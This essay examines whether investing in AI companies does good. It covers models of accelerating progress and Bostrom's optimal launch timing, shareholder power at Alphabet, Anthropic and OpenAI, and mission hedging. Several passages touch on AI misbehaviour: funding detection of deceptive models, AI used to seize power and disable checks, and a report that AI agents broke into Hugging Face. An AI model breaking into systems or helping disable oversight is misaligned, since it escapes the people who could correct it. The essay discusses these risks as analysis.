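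Suppose that war has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying humanity until better technology removes the danger. Getting that technology a year sooner saves 0.1% of 80,000 units, or 80, and gives up 1. If the danger instead comes from training a new kind of AI, the world faces it whether the training happens this year or next, and going faster may leave less time to prepare. People who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about the sign of *v* because they disagree about which hazard is larger.

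### Objections from readers

In the online discussion of Ord's essay, one reader argued that factory farming may give the present negative value. If technology or social change will eventually end factory farming, the reader argued, skipping a year of the present is good even if humanity also ends sooner. Ord agreed that this could be correct, but said it is very different from the usual case for progress, whose supporters tend to think the world is already good. In the formula, if the present has a value of −1, advancing progress by one year produces a gain of 1 instead of a loss.

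Another reader doubted that anyone can advance science, institutions and morals all at the same pace. Ord pointed to the essay's passage on *differential progress*, advancing some areas relative to others. If advancing everything is harmful but advancing some parts is good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything. This might be a reason to favour moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even to delay technology.

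The objection applies strongly to AI investors, whose money buys only one kind of progress. If AI arrives 16 hours sooner while laws and safety research stay on their old schedule, the path has changed as well as the arrival time. This could be good, for example if AI helps develop a vaccine before the next pandemic, or bad if developers know less about controlling each model when they build it. An evaluator can include this effect in *v* or in *T*, the value of trajectory changes, but not both.

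A sceptical reader thought that the effects of anything we do now fade to almost nothing within a few centuries. Ord replied that quality of life in the year 3000 depends on what humanity has achieved by then rather than on the date. If the world had reached its year-1000 state a year earlier, he would expect it to have had 2025's technology in 2024. Another participant showed that the result also holds in a world full of random events, as long as the chance of extinction depends only on the level of progress. The sceptic accepted the logic but considered the scenario too unlikely and untestable to guide real decisions.

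The lead from a one-off investment mostly fades within two years. Ord's formula for a temporary advancement is *A* × (value when the effect ends − present), where *A* is the length of the lead. If a 16-hour lead disappeared when annual value had risen by only 5%, it would be worth about 48 minutes of present life. An investor can't claim the full *A* × (final − present) without a reason to expect the lead to last.

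*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, argues that we should bet on progress even if we don't know how humanity will end. Worlds where humanity destroys itself probably end early, before people have spread to other planets or learned to govern themselves well. Most of the total value is therefore in worlds that end at a fixed date, where progress helps. But the essay concedes that the bet fails if self-destruction is likely enough, for example if it is 15 times as likely as a fixed end and the worlds with a fixed end are only 10 times as valuable.

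The argument also relies on total value, which is the wrong measure. A world that lasts longer has more total value, but a day's head start is worth no more in it. The bet makes sense only if worlds with a fixed end have much better *final* years. That is plausible if people spread to other planets, but it doesn't follow from those worlds lasting longer.

### Progress that levels off

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued earlier that the speed of progress matters little in the long run, because limited physical resources must eventually slow it. He cites a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson: if growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as modern society. He concludes that our distant descendants will live in a world where progress has mostly ended, whether that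 happens a century sooner or later.

Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. People alive over the next hundred years would have much better lives, but everything after that would happen 100 years sooner. He thinks the long run depends more on whether people learn to solve problems faster than they create them.

One critic replied that some threats, such as asteroids and hostile aliens, do arrive at times that don't depend on a society's progress, so a more advanced society would have a better chance of surviving them. Christiano put their combined probability at less than 0.01% a year, while the critic noted that 0.01% a year adds up to about 10% over a thousand years. But a one-year lead helps only if the threat arrives in the one year when the society is ready because of that lead. At 0.01% a year, this protection adds 8 units in the 10,000-year example,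 about as much as the advancement itself adds. For a 16-hour lead, the chance that a threat arrives in the corresponding 16 hours is less than one in five million.

Ord replies to Christiano that levelling off doesn't make an advancement worthless. If value stays at 10 units a year for thousands of years and the end date is fixed, reaching that level a year sooner still adds 9 units. He thinks Christiano's argument shows that preventing catastrophe probably matters more than speed, but not that speed is as likely to be bad as good.

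### What people alive now could gain

The strongest argument for speed is that some people will die before slower progress can help them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) instead counts the value of all future lives. A civilisation spread across many worlds could produce so much value each year that even a short delay would lose a great deal of it. But Bostrom also showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of losing that future. In the 10,000-year example, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of roughly 90 years.

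In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people who already exist. He assumes they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would cure ageing and raise that average to 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If a successful superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

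Waiting may be better than either option, because safety research can reduce the danger. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time, in years, is:

(1 ÷ *c*) × ln(*p* × (*m* + *c*) ÷ (*m* − *m*′))

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *c* is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, *m* is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), and *m*′ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400). If the result is negative, launching at once is best. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times:

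| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense when the danger is high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Discounting later years can lengthen the best wait. For example, with a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

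The best wait also depends heavily on the death rate. The formula uses 2.5% a year, but Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die each day, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population a year. At 0.8%, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from eight months to about 11 years. The right answer is somewhere in between, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

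With the same figures, *v* can be positive or negative for an investor. Suppose $1 billion a year brings superintelligence, and the medicine that follows, 16 hours sooner. About 113,000 people would otherwise have died in those hours. If launching has a 5% risk of killing all 8 billion people, and that risk falls by 10% a year, launching 16 hours sooner saves about 108,000 lives on average, because there is a 95% chance of success. It also raises the risk slightly, which adds about 77,000 expected deaths. If the risk is 20%, launching sooner saves about 91,000 lives on average but adds about 308,000 expected deaths. Launching sooner is therefore good for people alive now at a 5% risk and bad at a 20% risk.

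This comparison assumes that progress in safety research depends only on how much time passes. In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that it is fastest once researchers can study the finished system, with rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a slowdown. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and pause briefly before deploying it, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For an investor who accepts this argument, the case for speeding up development depends partly on whether anyone will actually pause before deployment.

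Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't support any particular policy on its own, but critics worry that people will use it to justify one. *Full speed ahead* treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as the whole of ethics, but thinks it is worth working out what one part of a more complex view implies.

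Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) considers humanity's survival instead of individual lifespans. As Bostrom summarises it, humanity should wait to launch AGI until another year of safety work would improve its chances of survival by no more than the yearly risk from other dangers. For example, if other dangers carry a 0.1% risk each year and safety work removes 2% of the remaining AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk falls to about 5%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

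AI could bring faster economic growth as well as longer lives. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for that growth. The 2023 working-paper version assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use, a figure he says is made up. Under these assumptions, it is best to keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a person's annual consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. For an average American, a year of life is currently worth about six times annual consumption.

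How long people should use AI depends on how quickly the benefits of extra wealth shrink. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer if they survived but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefits shrink faster, in a standard version with a ceiling on wellbeing, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, growth divided by risk is 5, below the threshold of six, so they shouldn't use AI at all.

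However, Jones finds that even the cautious version can justify large risks if AI also lowers death rates, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. His results are therefore closer to Bostrom's than they first appear. For people alive now, the case for speed depends mostly on whether AI will greatly extend their lives, and much less on how rich it will make them.

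### Changes that last

Ord asks whether each supposed improvement would have happened later anyway, and if so, it doesn't count as a trajectory change. People in at least five parts of the world invented farming independently, so whoever did it first probably only brought it forward. The phonetic alphabet appeared only once, so its inventors may have changed history more. Ord would call a change lasting if its effect persists for at least a tenth of humanity's future.

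An investment might change which company or country leads, though the evidence on whether leading companies differ much in safety is mixed. Leads also tend to shrink as followers copy the leader. At the rate of catching up in Gan's two-country model, the eight-day lead that $1 billion could give one company would halve in about six months. A lead would shrink even during an agreed pause. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause would need fewer than six after two years.

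Leadership has a lasting effect only if the leader does something irreversible while it is ahead. It might be the first to build AI that improves itself, or set a technical standard that everyone else builds on. It could also pause for safety checks before a dangerous launch. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause because it ends when a competitor catches up. But trying to put the right company in front can make the race worse. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the developers who most distrust their rivals on safety have the strongest incentive to race.

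The timing of development can change the outcome by changing how much safety work comes before each capability. In Gan's model, safety knowledge accumulates and lowers the risk from every later AI system. In one scenario, a lab cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8% by first putting all its compute into safety research and then following its original development path. This holds even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet both its safety limit and its deadline. The delay is feasible because the lab's compute quadruples each year. If the lab starts a year late, it needs only an eighth of its compute to follow the path, instead of half, and can use much of the rest for safety. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

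Safety knowledge has a lasting effect if it still applies to later models, developers use it, and it arrives in time. Suppose an investor funds research on detecting deceptive models, and researchers find a method three months sooner than they otherwise would have. This prevents a catastrophe only if someone would have deployed a dangerous model in those three months. If the investor's money also brings that model forward by three months, the method again comes too late.

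A company or government might use advanced AI to gain power that nobody can take back. Ord notes that a worldwide totalitarian regime could permanently lower the quality of life without killing anyone. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause on AI might require a powerful system of control, so attempts to slow AI could also contribute to this risk. Ordinary changes of ownership are rarely permanent, because courts, voters and competitors can reverse them. A change in control lasts if whoever controls the AI can use it to disable those checks.

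If such a regime halved the value of the future in the 10,000-year example, it would reduce that value by 40,000 units. Raising the regime's probability by one in a million would mean an expected loss of 0.04 units, more than twice the gain from a 16-hour advancement with a fixed end (0.016). Nobody can measure so small a change in probability, and an investment could raise or lower the probability. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a large value for *T*. An evaluator needs a specific reason to think that funding this company makes concentrated power more or less likely.

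Most improvements in values would probably happen eventually even without help. But if people build AI systems that preserve their original goals and train every later system to share them, the values of one period could guide the world for a very long time, and improving those values would make every later year better. In the example, a 1% improvement that lasts to the end is worth 800 units, while one that disappears after a century at roughly the present level of value is worth 1. A company policy on what its models should value could have the larger effect only if it still shapes the systems in use when values become hard to change.

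## Shareholder influence, use of profits and public endorsement

An investor's influence, use of profits and public endorsement can matter even when its money is fully replaceable. In the identity, influence and endorsement belong under *N* and the use of profits under *P*. The size of each effect depends on how the foundation differs from the buyer it displaced.

### Selling shares or voting them

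Shareholders who object to a company's conduct can sell their shares (*exit*) or keep them and try to change the company (*voice*). *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) finds that voice achieves the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while exit does so only if everyone is significantly responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voice, but neither generally achieves the best outcome.

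Shareholders who care only a little about other people can still have reason to vote for a proposal that lowers profits. Suppose longer safety testing would cost a company $1 billion in profit and prevent $5 billion of harm to other people. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company loses $1,000 if a proposal to require the testing passes, while society as a whole gains $4 billion. Even someone who values a dollar to society at a thousandth of a cent should vote in favour, because $4 billion is then worth $40,000 to them. Their vote will probably not decide the outcome, but if it doesn't, they also lose no money by voting in favour.

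Someone who sells their shares gives up the future returns whether or not the company changes, and another investor takes their place. In an earlier version of the paper, *Exit vs. Voice*, Broccardo and colleagues show that people's incentives to vote match society's interests if they are well diversified, but their incentives to join a divestment campaign don't necessarily do so. In the example, an owner with a fifth of the company would lose $200 million from the proposal and would support it only if they valued a dollar to society at more than five cents.

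Berk and van Binsbergen, who found that divestment barely changes the cost of capital, also recommend that investors keep their shares and use them to influence companies. Knowledge at Wharton gives van Binsbergen's example of a green proposal with 49% support, which would pass if investors with a little over 1% more of the votes backed it. In a $1 trillion company, 1% of the shares costs $10 billion, so the foundation can't buy enough votes and has to persuade other shareholders. The hedge fund Engine No. 1 did this in 2021, when it won three seats on ExxonMobil's board with the support of BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Persuading other shareholders fails if founders or a controlling non-profit hold most of the votes.

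### What investors can do at Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI

Ordinary shares in a public company usually come with a vote on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders. Large investors in private companies often negotiate for more. Some, like Open Philanthropy at OpenAI, get a board seat, which lets them hear about major plans early and help choose the chief executive. Others get *information rights*, which entitle them to see accounts and budgets. They usually have to keep this information confidential, so an investor who learns of a danger may not be free to warn anyone.

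Investors can also attach conditions to their money by contract. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, describes how the chip company AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. A safety-minded investor could similarly make each payment depend on outside tests of new models. But a company that can easily get the same money elsewhere will refuse terms it dislikes, so an investor with a low *a* will rarely get such terms. Zinner also cautions that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

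At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders hold most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) reports that all ten shareholder proposals failed on 5 June. One proposal, to give every share an equal vote, won an estimated 96% of the votes from shares other than Class B but only 31% of all votes. Those other shares therefore had only about 32% of the votes at the meeting (0.31 ÷ 0.96), so the proposal would have failed even if all their owners had supported it. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) finds that most independent shareholders at both Alphabet and Meta have backed equal votes and lost for the same reason.

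The shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet would have failed even without the founders' votes. Three of the ten proposals concerned AI, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Alphabet Inc*: one on the board's oversight of AI, one on AI-generated misinformation, and one on how Alphabet oversees its use of data for AI. Excluding the Class B votes would have changed only the results on equal votes and executive pay. Support for an earlier proposal, which sought an independent assessment of how Google's AI-driven advertising affects human rights, was also low, at 14.29%, according to the investor network PRI.

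Even very large investors have had limited success. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that investors managing $1.15 trillion, supported by Norway's sovereign wealth fund, were pressing Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. All the shareholder proposals failed the next day. Alphabet may still respond to some of the criticism, since managers sometimes make concessions to avoid a public dispute with large shareholders. However, a $10 million holding adds very little to that pressure.

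Public shareholders have even less formal power at Anthropic. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. Public shareholders own Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The seven co-founders jointly control a single Class F share, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Strategic partners mostly own Class N shares, which have no vote on these matters. After the IPO, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares.

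The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, so the founders don't choose the whole board. The trust has up to five trustees, who choose their own successors and have no financial stake in Anthropic. It has no authority over strategy or daily management, so its power comes mainly from choosing directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

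Public shareholders' votes could decide a question at Anthropic if the founders disagreed. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share also disappears if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. Otherwise, an investor who wants to change Anthropic would do better to persuade a founder or trustee, which doesn't require owning any shares.

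The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Outside investors don't elect any directors. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, slightly more than the Foundation's 26%, but this stake gave it no power to choose directors.

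The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who own no shares, have had more influence on OpenAI's rules than most investors. They obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing the restructuring. When deciding on safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, and the Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, cites the committee chair's testimony that the committee had formally requested delays twice.

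The same group found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. OpenAI had a year from the restructuring to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, and had not done so by September 2026. In June, OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation will keep its powers after an IPO.

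Some investors hope for influence without formal rights. The Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation bought non-voting shares in Anthropic in 2024. ImpactAlpha's *How impact investments in Anthropic can strengthen responsible innovation in tech* suggests that they could still advise the company on subjects such as labour rights, and quotes a governance expert who expects them to have "an outsized voice". The article appeared in the month they announced the purchase, too early to show whether they had any influence. Even if Anthropic does listen to the Ford Foundation about labour rights, it might have done so if Ford had owned no shares.

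### Would the vote have mattered?

A vote has counterfactual influence only if it changes the result and the replacement investor would have voted differently. For a single decision:

chance of changing the decision = chance that the vote is decisive × chance that the replacement would have voted differently

Suppose a startup offers the foundation one of its five board seats. The trustees expect the board to vote on whether to delay a risky model, and think there is a 10% chance that the other four directors will be evenly split. If there is a 50% chance that a venture fund's director in that seat would have voted the other way, the foundation's seat has a 5% chance of changing the decision. If a delay is worth $1 billion to society, the seat is worth $50 million on average, even if the foundation's money is fully replaceable.

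The same $10 million would buy about 112,000 Anthropic shares at $88.91, their closing price on 20 November. The votes attached to them matter only if the founders can't agree, which might happen on 1% of important questions. Suppose shareholders then cast 10 billion Class A votes, and support is equally likely to fall anywhere from 40% to 60%, a range of 2 billion votes. The chance that 112,000 votes are decisive is about 1 in 18,000. Multiplying this by the 1% chance of disagreement and a 50% chance that the replacement would have voted differently gives about 1 in 3.6 million. If the decision is worth $1 billion, the votes are worth about $280.

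The test also applies to advice. If the foundation's director warns the board about a danger, the warning makes a difference only if nobody else would have given it, or if the board would have taken it less seriously from someone else. An investor with rare expertise may therefore have more influence than one with a larger stake.

Bostrom proposes *open global investment*, a system in which private companies would develop artificial general intelligence under government safety rules. People and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies. He presents it as an alternative to a national project like the Manhattan Project or an international laboratory like CERN. Countries that owned part of the leading companies would share in the profits, which might make them less anxious to win a race to develop the technology.

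One supporter suggested that countries could buy only existing shares of public companies, to avoid speeding up AI. This would probably work for a small purchase, but a group of sovereign funds spending hundreds of billions of dollars could push up share prices and make it easier for the companies to raise money. Wider ownership also wouldn't give these countries much control under the current voting rules at Alphabet, Anthropic or OpenAI. Any safety benefits would therefore have to come mostly from government rules, or from countries having less reason to race.

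### Investing in AI to pay for safety

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that other investors would have replaced his money. He also says that the amount he gives rises and falls with his wealth, and that his donations are needed more in worlds where AI progresses faster. A critic noted that grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he gives, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. That list omits about half of his giving. Tallinn says crypto prices also influence his giving, so the rise doesn't show how much AI profits contributed.

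The profits overstate *P*, because the foundation could have earned money elsewhere. Suppose its $10 million of AI shares grow to $30 million, while the same money in a diversified fund would have grown to $20 million. Choosing AI shares gives it an extra $10 million for grants. The investor it displaced has $10 million less, assuming they bought the diversified fund instead. If the foundation's grants do ten times as much good per dollar as that investor's spending, choosing AI shares does the same good as $9 million of extra grants.

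However, the foundation can't count on AI shares doing better. Other investors also want high returns, so share prices should already reflect most of what they know about AI's prospects. If AI shares have a higher expected return, it may be because they are riskier.

Spending the profits on safety does not make an investment harmless either. When the critic asked whether the safety work Tallinn supported had made up for the extra competition his investments encouraged, Tallinn agreed that this was an open question. An investor with an *a* near zero has less harm to make up for, so investing and spending the profits on safety is easier to defend for shares in a crowded IPO than for an early round that might otherwise have failed.

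### Mission hedging

Tallinn's argument that safety money is worth more when AI progresses quickly is an example of *mission hedging*, which means holding assets that pay most when the investor's cause most needs money. An environmental charity might buy oil shares because it will have more work to do if the oil industry thrives.

Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a dollar of safety funding does three times as much good if progress is fast. A $10 million investment in a diversified fund grows to $16 million in either case. The same investment in AI shares grows to $26 million if progress is fast and falls to $6 million if it is slow, which is also $16 million on average. If one unit of good is what $1 million of safety funding achieves under slow progress, spending the proceeds on safety achieves an average of 42 units with the AI shares (0.5 × 26 × 3 + 0.5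 × 6) and 32 with the fund.

This calculation leaves out two problems. Grants usually have diminishing returns, because donors fund the best projects first. AI shares can also fall when AI progresses quickly. Nvidia's shares fell by about 60% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table adds both problems to the example. With diminishing returns, the good done grows with the square root of the money spent. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.3 between share prices and AI progress, so the shares move in the expected direction only 65% of the time.

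| Investment | Value if AI is fast | Value if AI is slow | Average good, constant returns | Average good, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified fund | $16 million | $16 million | 32 | 8.0 |
| AI shares that always follow AI progress | $26 million | $6 million | 42 | 8.9 |
| AI shares with a correlation of 0.3 | $19 million on average | $13 million on average | 35 | 7.9 |

The last two columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. With diminishing returns and a weak correlation, mission hedging does slightly worse than the diversified fund, even though a dollar is three times as useful when AI progress is fast.

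A detailed analysis from 2022 reached a similar conclusion, that philanthropists probably should not mission-hedge AI progress. It compared AI shares with a diversified portfolio, made riskier with borrowed money, as investments for a donor who sells a little of an existing holding. The result depended mostly on how the value of safety funding changes with AI progress, how much AI progress varies, and how closely any investment tracks that progress.

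The data on the last question were discouraging. Across US industries, the average correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was only 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 after subtracting market-wide movements. Shares of chip companies had a correlation of 0.17 with progress on AI benchmarks, compared with 0.15 for the S&P 500. The estimated correlation for a simple portfolio of AI shares was 0.3 at best.

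The analysis also assumed that AI shares would return less for their risk than a worldwide portfolio. AI shares would return 7% a year with a volatility of 25%, while the worldwide portfolio would return 5% with a volatility of 9%. An investor willing to accept a volatility of 30% could borrow to buy 3.3 times as much of the worldwide portfolio. If borrowing costs 2%, the expected return is about 12% (3.33 × 5% − 2.33 × 2%), compared with about 8% for AI shares scaled up to the same volatility. Mission hedging would have to make up for this difference of about four percentage points a year.

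Hedging didn't look better in most of the cases tested, but it did when AI shares were especially volatile and followed AI progress closely. In another version of the model, wealth keeps growing until transformative AI arrives, so fast progress leaves less time for investments to grow. Hedging didn't look better in that version with any plausible inputs. The author acknowledged that the assumed value of safety funding was largely invented, and that a different assumption could change the result.

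Some of the inputs are now out of date. The benchmark data end before ChatGPT's release, and investors can now buy shares in Anthropic, whose business depends much more on AI than Google's did in 2022. Borrowing is also more expensive, and borrowing at 5% to buy an asset that earns 5% adds risk but no return. These changes strengthen the case for hedging, but Anthropic's shares are still an imperfect hedge because they could fall if AI progressed quickly and OpenAI won most of the customers.

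### When the money becomes available

Profits help only if the investor can sell the shares in time to use the money. Tallinn calls illiquidity a big constraint on his giving and also says that his policy does not work well if advanced AI arrives very soon. Suppose the foundation owns private shares worth $50 million on paper that it can't sell for five years, but the most useful safety research has to happen in the next two. The proceeds would come too late to fund that research. The foundation could borrow against the shares, but a lender would probably offer much less than their full value.

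The 2026 IPOs could turn much of this paper wealth into donations. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a projection rather than a commitment and that it covers giving to all causes. Anthropic has now gone public, but OpenAI has not.

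According to Anthropic's own figures, each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. At the closing price on 20 November, those pledges total about $120 billion. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a Public Benefit Fund. If even a small part of this money goes to AI safety, the best safety projects may no longer need the foundation's extra $10 million.

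Wealthier donors therefore weaken the case for mission hedging. If AI progresses quickly and AI shares rise sharply, there is more dangerous AI to deal with, but many other safety donors also become richer. In the example with diminishing returns, even AI shares that always follow AI progress do better than the diversified fund only if a dollar is at least 1.4 times as useful when AI progresses quickly as when it does not. Other donors' money could push that ratio below 1.4.

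A crash in AI shares would have the opposite effect. If prices halve because progress has slowed, safety donors lose money when they need it less, as mission hedgers intend. But if rising interest rates halve prices while progress continues, safety groups lose funding as the danger grows. Redwood Research, which helped OpenAI investigate how its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Such a group has good reason to keep reserves and look for donors whose wealth does not depend on AI.

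### Endorsement and the choices of similar investors

Wei Dai had three reasons for declining to invest in Anthropic, none of which depends on whether his money was replaceable. He did not want to signal approval of the company's plans and views on safety, or to take part personally in work that he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

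An investor's endorsement can be hard to replace even when their money is easy to replace. Tallinn's endorsement, for example, may have helped Anthropic recruit researchers worried about AI risk. People learn nothing about Anthropic from a foundation that owns it through an index fund. To estimate an endorsement's effect, an evaluator has to ask who will hear about the investment, what they might do differently, and whether someone they trust equally would have invested anyway.

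One of Tallinn's critics suggested a way to limit this effect. An investor who thinks a company may do more harm than good, but invests because others would fund it anyway, could publish those concerns first. Engineers could then read them before applying for a job, and executives would find it harder to claim the investor's approval. The critic also warned that investing can make it socially harder to speak out later, which is another reason to publish before investing.

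Some critics also think investors should look beyond their own money and choose a policy for everyone who reasons as they do, because those people will tend to reach the same decision. *Functional decision theory* (FDT) is a more formal version of this idea, in which people should choose as if they were selecting the output of a decision procedure everywhere it is used. Tallinn accepts that this makes the criticism of his investments fair. He adds that his policy has been similar to those of Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

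The argument can change the numbers a great deal, but only if the group of similar investors is large enough. In the earlier example of a lab that wants $500 million and has offers of $800 million, suppose each similar investor has offered $10 million. If 20 of them leave, the offers fall to $600 million and the round still fills, so *a* is zero for the whole group. If 50 leave, the offers fall to $300 million and the lab raises $200 million less than it wanted, so *a* for the group is 0.4, assuming the lab can't attract anyone else by lowering its price.

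The policy argument is therefore weak for Anthropic's IPO, where orders were for about six times the shares on offer. Even if half the demand was inflated, the offering would have fallen short only if more than two thirds of the genuine buyers had stayed away. The argument is much stronger for 2021, when, by Anj Midha's account, few venture capitalists wanted to invest in Anthropic, and a handful of people worried about AI risk provided much of the money.

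Wei Dai himself rejects the use of FDT here. He says he is confused about how to apply such theories in practice, and relies on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He guesses that human decisions have very little of the logical connection that FDT requires. Two investors may differ in their tolerance for risk, their ethical views and their trust in a company's founders, so one may decline while the other invests. He suspects that, if anyone could work out the mathematics for humans, the group of people whose decisions are logically connected would typically contain little more than copies of the same person in other possible universes.

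Another participant argued that FDT can influence only people who also follow it. If an investor declines because of FDT, investors who have never heard of the theory will go on investing as before. Someone else replied that a less strict version might allow for partial similarity between people. That would give an investor some responsibility for others' choices, though nobody offered a way to measure how much.

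Tallinn and Moskovitz made similar investments, but they know many of the same people and may have heard the same advice, so the similarity doesn't settle the question. If one investor's refusal persuades others to refuse, which is more likely when the refusal is public, an evaluator can include that effect in *a* without a special decision theory. FDT adds something only where the investors can't observe or influence each other, which is where the evidence that their choices are correlated is weakest.

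### Donors who own AI shares

Wei Dai's concern about bias also applies to foundations that own AI shares and fund AI safety. In an online discussion of AI investments, one critic compared such foundations to climate donors who own oil companies. The critic mainly worried that the foundations would find reasons not to support a pause in AI development, or would keep putting off selling their shares while prices were rising.

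Suppose the foundation owns $100 million of Anthropic shares and is considering a $5 million grant to a campaign for a pause. If the campaign has a 10% chance of success, and success would halve the value of the shares, the foundation expects to lose another $5 million. The grant appears to its trustees to cost twice as much as it would cost a foundation with no AI shares. The loss matters because it would reduce later grants. But a pause could affect billions of people, and trustees who have watched their endowment grow may give that $5 million too much weight.

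One participant suggested holding the shares in a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity, so that the donor has no personal gain. The critic replied that people also enjoy being able to give away a billion dollars, so the bias would remain. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a stricter approach, which aims to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. A foundation could similarly let people with no AI holdings decide on grants that might affect AI companies, though they would still know where the foundation's money came from.

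Selling the shares would remove most of the conflict, but a defender of AI holdings argued that the cost could be enormous. If advanced AI makes AI companies worth ten times as much while other shares stay flat, a donor who has sold misses nearly all of the gain. The critic considered index funds an acceptable compromise. Their owners now give up less of the potential gain than they used to, because AI-heavy companies make up about 30% of the S&P 500. In the same scenario, a fund with 30% in AI shares would grow to 3.7 times its original value, compared with 1.45 times for a fund with 5%. The fund with 30% would also leave its owner with more of the conflict.

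## Which benefits and harms to count

An investor who changes what an AI company does should be held responsible only for benefits and harms that would not have happened otherwise. Much of what AI companies appear to achieve would have happened a little later anyway, or been done by a rival.

### A benefit that comes sooner

Suppose an AI company designs a drug that saves 40,000 lives a year, or 800,000 over 20 years. If another company would have launched the same drug three months later, the earlier launch saves 10,000 additional lives. An investor whose money moved the launch forward by three days gets credit for about 330 lives. Under this *time-shift rule*, the gain from bringing a steady benefit forward is its yearly value multiplied by the number of years gained. The same rule applies to harms.

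The length of the delay is uncertain, so the evaluator needs its average rather than its most likely value. If there is an 80% chance that the drug would have come three months later and a 20% chance that it would have come ten years later, the average delay is 2.2 years and the expected gain is 88,000 lives, nearly all of it from the ten-year case.

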